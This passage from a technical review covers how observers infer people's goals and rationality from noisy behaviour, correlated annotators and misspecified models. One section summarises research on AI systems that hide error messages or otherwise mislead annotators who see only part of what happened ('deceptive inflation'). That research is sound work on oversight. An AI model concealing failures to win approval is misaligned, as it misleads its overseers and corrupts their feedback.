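The similarity s can be scaled from 0 for very different paths to 1 for identical ones, and the sum includes the path's similarity to itself. If the nine detours are identical, each has its weight divided by 9, so they count as one option and the inferred β is 1. If each has a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the divisor is 5, the detours count as 1.8 options, and the inferred β is 1.6. The method calculates similarity from features of the paths, such as their distance from an obstacle, so the observer has to decide which features matter.

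In an online study, Bobu and colleagues first offered people two equally short paths around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people, the true share could be from about 25% to 57%, so the extra paths may have had some effect.

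The count also affects what an observer learns about goals. The Boltzmann model gives a low probability to a demonstrated path with many good, similar alternatives, so an observer using the model learns too little from that path and too much from one with few similar alternatives. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS reduced the variation in conclusions drawn from one demonstration if the samples were small, but increased it when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations. Nobody knew the true reward functions, so the test measured consistency, not accuracy.

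Pairwise comparisons can also be used as a check. In the Boltzmann model, someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, must prefer A to C 88% of the time. Equivalently, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Dong and colleagues call this total the cycle sum. For their circle of two-thirds majorities, the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. Since pooling different people's answers can by itself create such a circle, the observer should calculate the sum for each person separately where possible.

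### Grouping, discounting and modelling

The simplest remedy is to group evidence that has a common source and count each group once. This works for near-identical detours or labels copied from one colleague, but the observer has to know which pieces of evidence share a source. In Kohli's study, grouping the models by company would have achieved little, because two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for models from different companies.

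If the groups are unknown, the observer can discount the evidence by replacing the number of labels with the effective number of independent labels. Five labels whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 have an effective number of 3.6. The odds are then 4^3.6 instead of 4^5, and the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.993.

Discounting the labels for their average correlation can be far too weak, because the same average can arise in different ways. For example, there might be a 10% chance that all the labels copy one source and a 90% chance that they are independent. The average correlation is still 0.1, but an observer who models possible copying reaches quite different conclusions.

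| Labels that all say "right" | Assuming independence | Discounting | Modelling a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.949 |
| 20 | over 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.819 |

With the third method, twenty unanimous labels are weaker evidence than five. Twenty independent labels with C = 0.8 would all be correct only about 1% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests that some labels were copied. *JABER* (2026) applies this idea to data annotation. It jointly estimates whether a label is correct and whether the annotators share a bias, and updates both estimates as new judgements arrive.

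Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to represent links between pairs of annotators. Each pair has a number that makes the two more or less likely to vote the same way. This number can depend on the true answer, so the observer can recognise a suspiciously large majority like the one for the scam email. With six language models as annotators, replacing a weighted vote that assumed independence with this model raised accuracy from 82% to 90% at judging whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% at detecting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at checking summaries.

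Kohli was less successful at improving on a majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual result and the one that independence predicted. Both ignore correlations, so this doesn't contradict the gains from the Ising model. But a method that did use correlations to set the weights was unstable, closing 21% of the gap on one dataset and doing worse than a simple majority on another.

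No calculation can fully replace independent evidence. If annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of annotators would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. Nine annotators whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.5.

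## Telling a mistake from a false belief, a missing option or an intent to teach

Even independent evidence can mislead an observer who leaves out a possible explanation for the behaviour. Suppose a woman who dislikes traffic walks home along the main road five evenings in a row, although the route through the park would suit her better. She may be careless, but she may also think the park closes at dusk, or never have noticed its gate. She may be teaching her son the way to school, buying bread on the main road, or still learning how long each route takes after moving house. An observer who considers only time and traffic would estimate a β of zero or less in every case.

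### False beliefs

People choose based on what they expect to happen, so a false belief changes the Q-values in the behaviour model. An observer can treat the person's beliefs as another unknown, as Evans and colleagues did for the walkers and the noodle shop. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a fuller version in which beliefs can change from step to step.

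A single action can be evidence about a person's goal or about their beliefs. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people looking for things at home, includes cases where someone passes a container without checking it. Either they think the object they want is elsewhere, or they want a different object. Suppose the milk is in the fridge, and someone walks past it and opens a cupboard. The observer thinks they are equally likely to want milk or a plate, and that 90% of people who want milk know where it is, while the rest think it is in the cupboard. Someone who wants milk and knows where it is would open the cupboard by mistake 5% of the time. Someone who wants a plate, or who wrongly thinks the milk is in the cupboard, would open it 90% of the time. The person then has an 87% chance of wanting a plate, a 9% chance of wanting milk and being wrong about where it is, and a 4% chance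 of having made a slip. If the observer has heard them ask for milk, the chance of a false belief rises to 67% and the chance of a slip to 33%.

Known goals are therefore useful for finding out what people believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer a person's beliefs about which state follows each action. The person first performs tasks with known rewards. The algorithm then adjusts the beliefs and a set of soft Q-values together to make this total as small as possible:

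−Σ log P(action | state) + (ρ/2) × Σ [Q(s, a) − believed value of (reward + γ × soft V(next state))]²

The first part is small when the Q-values predict the person's actions well. The second penalises Q-values that don't follow from the beliefs and the known rewards, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Once the algorithm has the beliefs, it can use them to infer unknown rewards in new tasks.

Suppose someone steering a cart towards a target on the right presses "left" nine times in ten. If moving towards the target is worth 1 point more than moving away, the best-fitting β is −2.2. If the person thinks the controls are reversed, it is 2.2. But with only one task, almost any behaviour can look sensible, because each press can be explained by a belief that it would take the person straight to the target. Tasks with different targets prevent this. If the same person presses "right" when the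 target is on the left, reversed controls explain both tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each button to do what some button really does. This made the inferred beliefs more accurate when they were close to the truth.

In a simulated grid world, an algorithm failed to recover the rewards of a person with false beliefs when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that had been inferred. Inferring rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from the way they pursue them.

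Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The beliefs that best explained their actions matched a slower version of the game. An assistant then replaced each key press with the action whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. The players' success rate rose significantly, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

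This is only indirect evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assistance also cut the average speed by 30%, which might help any player, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people may know how something works but plan with a simpler version of it to save effort. Telling the person the relevant fact is a more direct check. If the woman on the main road learns that the park stays open until ten and starts walking through it, her earlier choices were probably not careless.

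### Annotators who see only part of what happened

People who judge someone else's behaviour can also have false beliefs about that behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Annotators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but poor evidence that it had done so.

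*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry rule but compare the returns they expect, given what they saw. In one example, a software assistant can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 to the annotator if the log shows the error and −4 if the assistant hides it, while not trying is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention the program, the annotator thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant didn't try and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. That log then has an expected value of −0.8, so with β = 1 the annotator prefers it to the log with the error 90% of the time.

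If the assistant had in fact hidden a failure, a fully informed annotator with the same β would prefer the silent log only 27% of the time. An observer who knows what happened, and assumes that the annotator knows too, would estimate a β of −2.2 even though the annotator is quite careful. An observer making the same assumption while trying to learn the rewards would conclude that hiding errors is good.

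A program trained on such answers learns to do what looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that if this makes its policy worse than the optimal one, the policy has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the program looks better by making annotators overestimate it more. In "overjustification", it gives up real reward so that they underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, observations fully determined by what happened, and an optimal policy that doesn't look best to the annotator.

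Knowing exactly what annotators believe doesn't always solve the problem. In the example, if the observer takes the −3 for a visible failure as known, they could work out that the silent log has an expected value of −0.8, but several sets of values would give that average.

| Value of not trying | Value of a hidden failure | Average, weighted 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
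| −2 | 4 | −0.8 |

Under the last set, the assistant should hide its failures. The observer could rule this out by adding a comparison with a log that clearly shows the assistant didn't try. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, the feedback determines the returns except for a constant and any change that a reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the annotator's beliefs, whatever the annotator sees. In four simulated tests, training that ignored the annotator's limited view never led to the best policy. Training that allowed for it did so in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

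It is also unrealistic to suppose that annotators assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré assume instead that they think in terms of features:

score = Σ (how strongly they believe a feature is present) × (how much they value it)

For example, an annotator scores four blocks of code that differ in their syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The last block also has a security vulnerability, but the annotator misses it, sees only valid code and gives the block a score of 2, so validity is worth 2. Because they don't notice a vulnerability in any of the four blocks, a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits their scores as well as any other. If they then spot a vulnerability in a fifth block of valid code and give that block −3, a vulnerability must be worth −5, and the block they misjudged is really worth −3 as well.

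The observer can therefore recover the right values without correcting the annotator's mistake, but has to know that the annotator made it. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that could occur is a sum of scaled versions of the combinations the annotator perceives. Lang and Forré also prove that the observer can use a richer set of features than the annotator does, as long as the richer set can represent the annotator's values and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest taking such features from the internal workings of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

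The observer can sometimes show annotators what they missed and ask again. If most of their answers change, the problem was their limited view of the behaviour rather than carelessness.

### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the shelf, but the shopper hasn't noticed it. An observer who assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

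This kind of error can lead the observer to conclude the opposite of the truth. Suppose roadworks leave the woman only two routes home. Both take 20 minutes, but one has 10 minutes beside traffic and the other has 12. She dislikes both walking and traffic, so she takes the first. The observer doesn't know about the roadworks or the second route, and thinks she could also have taken the main road (8 minutes, 6 of them beside traffic) or the park (12 minutes, none beside traffic). Her route is the longest of the three the observer considers and has the most time beside traffic. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that she likes both walking and traffic or dislikes both, counts each minute of either as one point for or against a route, and assumes a β of 0.1. Her choice then raises the probability that she likes both from 50% to 90%.

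If the observer had included the route with 12 minutes of traffic, her route would no longer be the worst on the list. The best explanation would then be that she likes long walks but dislikes traffic, which is half right.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error on four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from their choice set, and a robot inferred the rewards using a different set. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with using the correct set, so a negative value means the error helped.

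| Who has the best option | The assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | smaller | 0.04 |
| Both sets | larger | −0.04 |
| Both sets | partly different | −0.001 |
| Only the assumed set | larger | 0.23 |
| Only the assumed set | partly different | 2.06 |

The regrets in the first two rows cancel out. If a person would choose the same option from either of two sets, swapping the real set and the assumed set reverses the sign of the regret, so the average must be zero when both arrangements are equally likely. The last row includes cases like the roadworks, where the person's choice is the worst option the observer considers. A few cases with very high regret account for most of the 2.06. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the highest regret in the last row was 24.7.

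Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This makes the worst kind of error less likely, but it isn't always safe. In another of their tests, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, but the robot assumed the person also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. With that one extra path, the regret was 0.67. Adding near-copies of an option can also inflate the estimate of β, as the nine detours did.

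If the person does something outside the set of options the observer assumed they had, the observer knows that the set is wrong. Otherwise, the observer can test whether the person missed an option by pointing it out and seeing whether they take it. For example, if a shopper picks a flashy packet of peanuts but switches to a cheaper one when shown it, they had overlooked the cheaper packet rather than preferred the flashy one.

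### Demonstrations meant to teach

Someone who knows that another person is learning from them may act inefficiently on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, which they first presented in 2016, give the example of a cook who washes their hands with exaggerated care to show that raw chicken is dangerous. Their model has three steps:

1. A person who is just doing the task makes Boltzmann choices.
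2. A learner who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the trajectory.
3. A teacher chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to P(true reward function | trajectory)^α, where a higher α means a more determined teacher.

Suppose going up and going right are equally good ways to set off for a café, so someone just going there picks each half the time. Someone going to the library sets off to the right 90% of the time. If a learner starts out thinking the two destinations are equally likely, seeing the person go up raises the probability of the café to 83%, and seeing them go right lowers it to 36%. A teacher going to the café therefore goes up 70% of the time if α = 1 and 99% of the time if α = 5.

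In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one of the two final approaches made the destination clearer. People showing a partner used the clearer approach on an average of 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for those who only had to reach the goal.

The second experiment is more relevant to measuring rationality. Its 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. People who were showing walked across as many safe colours as they could and went back and forth between them. They returned to tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. For four of the eight reward functions, this made the best-fitting β in an ordinary Boltzmann model much lower, with the largest drop being from 50 to 3.3. Yet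 the two groups earned about the same number of points, because people didn't lose points for walking on safe tiles. The teaching model fitted the behaviour of people who were showing better than the Boltzmann model did, even when the Boltzmann model could use a low β, so their detours weren't just noise.

A standard algorithm inferred the reward function more accurately from the teaching demonstrations, even though it assumed people were just doing the task. An observer who overlooks the intent to teach may therefore learn the person's goal well and still badly underestimate their rationality. Recording the person when they have no audience would expose the error, because the detours should disappear.

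### Goals that are not on the list

An observer can only infer goals that they have thought of. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) treat a low β for every candidate goal as a warning that the right goal is missing. They infer the goal and β together, scaling each goal's weights to the same overall size so that the β values are comparable. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every goal, the robot can stop and ask the person what they want.

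In their example, a robot arm learns to move a cup to a table. Its list of goals covers efficiency, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop.

| Demonstration | Inferred goal | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect path that stays close to the table | the right one | the highest available |
| Person's imperfect attempt at the same thing | the right one, with less confidence | moderately high |
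| Perfect path that keeps the cup away from a person's body | no goal stands out | the lowest available |

The third path is flawless, but none of the listed goals can explain it. An ordinary careless person's path, by contrast, usually still fits one goal better than the rest. But someone who moved the arm at random would produce the same result as the missing goal.

Bobu and colleagues also apply the idea to pushes on the arm. They first calculate the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, then estimate

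β = k / [2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²)]

where k is the number of joints and λ is the cost of effort. For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, an actual push with a squared size of 5 gives a β of 3.5 if the smallest has a squared size of 4, and 1 if it has a squared size of 1.5. Someone who pushes mostly sideways is probably not trying to bring the cup closer to the table. The robot then changes its estimate of the goal in proportion to the probability that the listed features explain the push. When a person was trying to keep a cup upright, which wasn't on the list, a robot with a fixed β wrongly learned about the distance to the table and began to move erratically. Estimating β largely prevented this, but the robot still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

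A longer list of goals can make it harder to notice that the true goal is missing. As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, some combination of the listed goals may still fit a single demonstration fairly well, and the remaining mismatch looks like slight noise. It takes many varied demonstrations to show that no single goal fits them all.

### People who are still learning

Choices that look biased may also come from someone who is learning in the best possible way. Psychologists often study learning by asking people to choose repeatedly between two options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. They usually assume that people update their estimate of an option by

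new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

and they fit separate learning rates α for good and bad news. In many studies, people seemed to learn more from good news about the option they chose, and more from bad news about the one they rejected. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that an unbiased learner can produce the same result. If someone starts out thinking that every probability is equally likely and uses Bayes' rule, their estimate after k successes in t results is (k + 1)/(t + 2). The next result changes it by

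(result − old estimate) / (t + 3)

After two successes in three results, for example, the estimate is 0.6, and a failure lowers it to 0.5. The learning rate for this update is 1/6, whether the result is a success or a failure. The rate falls from 1/3 for the first result to 1/13 for the eleventh, whereas the usual model assumes a constant rate.

When Godara simulated Bayesian learners and fitted the usual model to their behaviour, the learners appeared to have confirmation bias. Bayesian learners switch between options less as they become surer of their estimates. Because the model's learning rates are constant, it can't reproduce this decline by lowering them over time, but it can do so by giving less weight to evidence that contradicts the learner's choice.

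On data from people, the Bayesian model had the best average score, 22.1, compared with 23.3 for a model with confirmation bias. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalises extra parameters. The difference is small compared with the variation between people, and the biased model fitted better without the penalty. Godara therefore concludes only that people may be less biased than they seem, not that they are Bayesian.

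A new choice at the end of the task could separate the two explanations. If both options pay half the time, a Bayesian learner's estimates will approach 0.5, while a biased learner's will diverge, say to 0.7 for the favourite. The experimenter then teaches them about a third option that pays 60% of the time. The Bayesian should usually choose it over the favourite, while the biased learner should usually stay with the favourite. Godara proposes a test of this kind but hasn't run it.

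### What to check when β is low

An observer who gets a low β should first check whether the fitted model predicts the pattern of errors as well as their number. Suppose a person has three routes home and the best-fitting β is zero, so the model predicts that they take each route a third of the time. If they took the same route on all ten evenings observed, the probability of such a run under the model would be about one in 20,000. They are clearly not choosing at random, and a habit or something the observer has left out is a better explanation. Errors that vary from one occasion to the next are more likely to be careless.

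Next, the observer can fit each remaining explanation to some of the data and use it to predict behaviour in situations where the predictions differ. If the woman thinks that the park closes at dusk, she should walk through it on light summer evenings. If she is buying bread, she should take the main road in any light, but only when the bakery is open. Watching her on more evenings in the same conditions would add little. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that rewards inferred from observing people in environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences carry over to new environments, even when the observer can't identify the rewards completely.

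Experiments give stronger evidence, provided the observer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Explanation it supports if the apparent mistakes stop |
|---|---|
| Tell the person a fact, or show them what they couldn't see | false belief or hidden information |
| Point out another option | missing option |
| Remove the audience | intent to teach |
| Allow more practice | learning |
| Remove something the person may have wanted, such as the bakery | missing goal |

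More practice also helps people who plan badly, so this result needs more caution than the others. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids choosing between explanations by learning from examples with known rewards, as one of Shah and colleagues' methods did. This approach may be enough to infer what a person wants, but it doesn't show whether they made a mistake or lacked information.

The observer should usually question the person last, because a question such as "Did you know the park was open?" tells them that it was and can change what they do next. Asking what they knew and which options they noticed is more useful than asking why they acted as they did, because the observer can often check those answers against what the person could have seen.

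## How far the conclusion depends on the noise model

Suppose someone chooses 20 times among options worth 10, 9 and 0 to them, and takes the best one 19 times. An observer who knows these values wants to estimate how rational the person is. Under the Boltzmann model, the estimate depends heavily on which option the person took the one other time.

| | The slip was the option worth 9 | The slip was the option worth 0 |
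|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting β | 2.9 | 0.40 |
| Chance of the best option, according to the fitted Boltzmann model | 95% | 59% |
| Error rate, according to a fixed-error model | 5% | 5% |

The fixed-error model counts only the number of mistakes, but in the Boltzmann model one 10-point mistake lowers the fitted β as much as ten 1-point mistakes. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 0.40, the person would be expected to take the option worth 9 about eight times in 20, although they never did.

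An observer who knows the values can notice the poor fit. If the slip was the option worth 0, the record is about 18,000 times as probable under the fixed-error model as under the Boltzmann model. If it was the option worth 9, the record is twice as probable under the Boltzmann model. An observer who doesn't know the values may miss the poor fit and infer the wrong goal instead.

### A nearly right model and a badly wrong goal

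No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so observers need to know whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it sometimes doesn't. In their setting, the reward function depends on unknown parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

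KL divergence = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the true probability of an action and q(a) is its probability under the observer's model. If someone takes the better of two options 95% of the time and the model predicts 90%, the divergence is 0.017.

The theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. There is always a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Every action in the dataset is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

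A variation on their example shows how this can happen. Someone sets a slider between 0 and 1. High settings are better for them if θ is near 1, and low settings are better if θ is near 0. They choose 0.99, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But θ may be near 0. Suppose people with such a θ greatly overvalue settings in a window around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide, so they are a billion times as likely to choose a setting there as the model predicts. They would still do so less than once in a thousand tries, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Yet they are more likely to choose 0.99 than any setting outside the window.

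Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice. The quirk has to occur exactly where the data are and affect only people with one particular θ. The construction also needs continuous actions, because at a junction with four exits, making one exit a billion times as likely would completely change how the person behaves.

### When the error stays in proportion

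Their more encouraging theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. An action that has started to become less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again later. Under this assumption,

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits, so it can be small even if the model is wrong about situations that rarely arise. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true θ uniquely best fits the data under the true model, which sets aside ambiguity and sampling error.

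With unlimited data, the inferred θ fits at least as well as the true one under the observer's model, and no θ can fit better than the person's actual choice probabilities. The inferred and true θ therefore differ in fit by at most the KL divergence. Because the curve bends by at least c, a small difference in fit implies a small difference in θ. The published proof for limited data has a gap because it treats actions generated under the true θ as if the inferred θ had generated them.

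The bound's usefulness depends on c, and the bound is weakest for people who rarely make mistakes. For a Boltzmann choice between two options whose values differ by θ, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the better option. With β = 1, this is 0.25 when the options are equal but only 0.018 when they are 4 points apart. If θ could be as large as 4, a KL divergence of 0.01 would allow a typical error of about 1 point.

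Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which moving up from the centre is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so someone who moves up could have either a low θ or a high one.

They also work out how much two biases can contribute to the divergence. The person may have false beliefs about which states follow which actions, or may be myopic and plan with a discount factor γ* instead of the γ in the observer's model.

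KL divergence from false beliefs ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

KL divergence from myopia ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R × |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*)]

R is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed probabilities of the next state. Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be far too loose to be useful. With five actions, R = 1, γ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.97, the limit for myopia is 167. Guessing at random among five actions, when the person is completely predictable, would give a divergence of only 1.6.

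The experiments are therefore better evidence about realistic biases. On three small grids, a simulated person could go past squares of lava to a distant goal worth θ, or go to a nearer square worth 1. Every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance, and others discounted too steeply. The observer assumed that they had correct beliefs and the correct discount factor. Small divergences led to small errors in θ, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose. The results were similar in *Lunar Lander*, where θ was the position of the landing pad and the simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

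Hong and colleagues also collected *Lunar Lander* games from ten people, who often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. They trained a program to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The error in θ shrank as the share of the human policy grew.

This test is less demanding than it sounds. Each model was a blend of a wrong answer and the right one, whereas researchers trying to improve a model of people don't have the right answer to mix in. Pooling the ten players also removed the differences between them. In all of these experiments the observer had to infer only one number, so one part of the reward function had little room to compensate for an error in another.

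### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly which errors in the behaviour model are harmless when every reward function is possible and the observer has unlimited data. They judge harmlessness by two standards. The stricter one requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while the other only requires it to have the same optimal policies.

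| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the full ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | a wrong β, and nothing else | any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong β, and nothing else | no simple description |
| Strict optimality | none | none |

A wrong β is harmless here because the observer can compensate by rescaling the rewards. The value of β can even vary with the person's goal, since each goal then has its own scale.

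A person with a fixed error rate meets only the weaker standard. Say they choose among options worth 10, 9 and 0, and take the best 95% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 will infer that the best option is worth ln(0.95/0.025) ≈ 3.6 points more than either of the others. The observer correctly identifies the best option but thinks the other two are equally good, and won't know which one the person would prefer if the best were unavailable. An optimistic or myopic person may fail even the weaker standard, because the action they take most often may not be the best one.

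Assuming strict optimality is a poor way to infer someone's preferences, even when they do choose optimally. If their best option is always available, they always take it, and their choices never reveal how they rank the others.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Under any of these models, an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another) can't be sure of inferring even the right optimal policies. Suppose a person with β = 1 can take 1 point now or follow a two-step plan that gives 2 points at the first step and nothing at the second. They follow the plan 73% of the time. Their discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.95. The observer can then explain the person's behaviour equally well by inferring that the plan loses 93 points at the first step and gives 100 at the second, because −93 + 0.95 ×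 100 = 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan with those rewards would be worth −3. An observer who inferred them and later learned the person's real discount factor would therefore think the person's usual choice was a mistake.

Making the error smaller doesn't remove the problem. If the observer assumed 0.901, a cost of 4,503 and a payment of 5,000 would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a slippery grid to show the effect of assuming the wrong transition probabilities. Someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these movements. Another might take away 1 point for going straight right and give 2 points for either diagonal. Both give an average of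 1 point for trying to go right. If the rewards for the corresponding leftward movements have the opposite signs, people with the two reward functions behave identically on the slippery grid. But if moves were exact, the first reward function would favour going right and the second would favour going left. An observer who wrongly believes that moves are exact will infer the same thing about both people, and so will be wrong about at least one of them.

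A slightly wrong discount factor might still be acceptable if the inferred reward function were always close to the true one. To test this, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions. They remove whatever can't affect the ranking of policies from each function, scale what remains to a length of 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that is zero everywhere is 0.5 away from any function that ranks some policies above others, so an observer could get 0.5 without learning anything.

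They prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. The only exception is that the discount factor can be wrong in an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

The measure is strict. For the person with the 5% error rate, the values the observer infers are 0.46 away from the true values of 10, 9 and 0, even though both sets rank the same option first.

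Another of their theorems covers small errors of any kind. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the person's policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This is because a person may barely prefer one option to another. With β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the conclusion.

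Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because two large rewards can still be nearly equal, as when tea is worth 100.01 points and coffee 100. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Getting someone's preference backwards also does them little harm if they barely care, but Skalse and Abate's measure rescales every reward function to the same length, so this reversal counts as much as any other.

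### Why the results seem to conflict

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better inferences about their goals, while Skalse and Abate conclude that tiny errors in those models can ruin the inferences. Both conclusions can be right because the two groups asked different questions.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | those described by θ, with limited rewards and a unique best fit | all of them |
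| Error in the behaviour model | averaged over the states the person visits, for the true goal | considered for every possible goal |
| Error in the inferred goal | squared difference in θ | difference in how it ranks policies |
| Conclusion | the average error is limited | the worst case has no useful limit |

If no reward can be larger than 10 points, the plan that costs 93 points and pays 100 is ruled out, and the most extreme explanation of this kind is a plan that costs 7.5 points and pays 10. That plan is worth 2 points with a discount factor of 0.95 and 1.5 with 0.9, so it still beats the certain point. An observer who assumed 0.901 instead of 0.9 would misjudge its value by at most 0.01 points. With limited rewards, the possible distortion in this example shrinks along with the error in the discount factor, as in Hong and colleagues' result for myopia.

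Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error in θ by a squared difference. Doubling every reward changes θ a great deal without changing what the person should do, while preferring tea by 0.01 points and preferring coffee by 0.01 points give nearly the same θ but lead to opposite choices. This is a good objection if the observer only wants to know which options are better, but it is less convincing if the observer also needs to know how much better, since a ranking leaves that out. They also criticise the assumption that the data determine θ uniquely, because it is false in most real tasks.

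The pessimistic theorems become more relevant as the observer gives the reward function more freedom. Estimating how much a commuter dislikes traffic, given a known penalty for each minute of walking, is close to Hong and colleagues' setting, while fitting a separate reward to every state and action is close to Skalse and Abate's. A prior that makes enormous rewards improbable brings the second case closer to the first. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward functions in this way can remove their counterexamples, but helps only if the true reward function is still allowed.

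Even a correct behaviour model doesn't guarantee that the inferred goal will be useful in other conditions. Two people on the slippery grid can behave identically but want opposite things once the ground is dry. Observing them on both surfaces would reveal the difference.

### Why a wrong β matters less with more data

Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless seems to contradict the simulations of Ghosal and colleagues, in which overestimating β did serious damage. The observers in those simulations had only a few responses to learn from and a fixed list of possible reward functions, and both limits help explain the difference.

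For example, a person with β = 1 who prefers tea to coffee by 1 point chooses tea 73% of the time. An observer assumes that β is 5 and assigns the same prior to four possibilities: tea is better by 1 point, tea is better by 0.2, coffee is better by 1, or coffee is better by 0.2.

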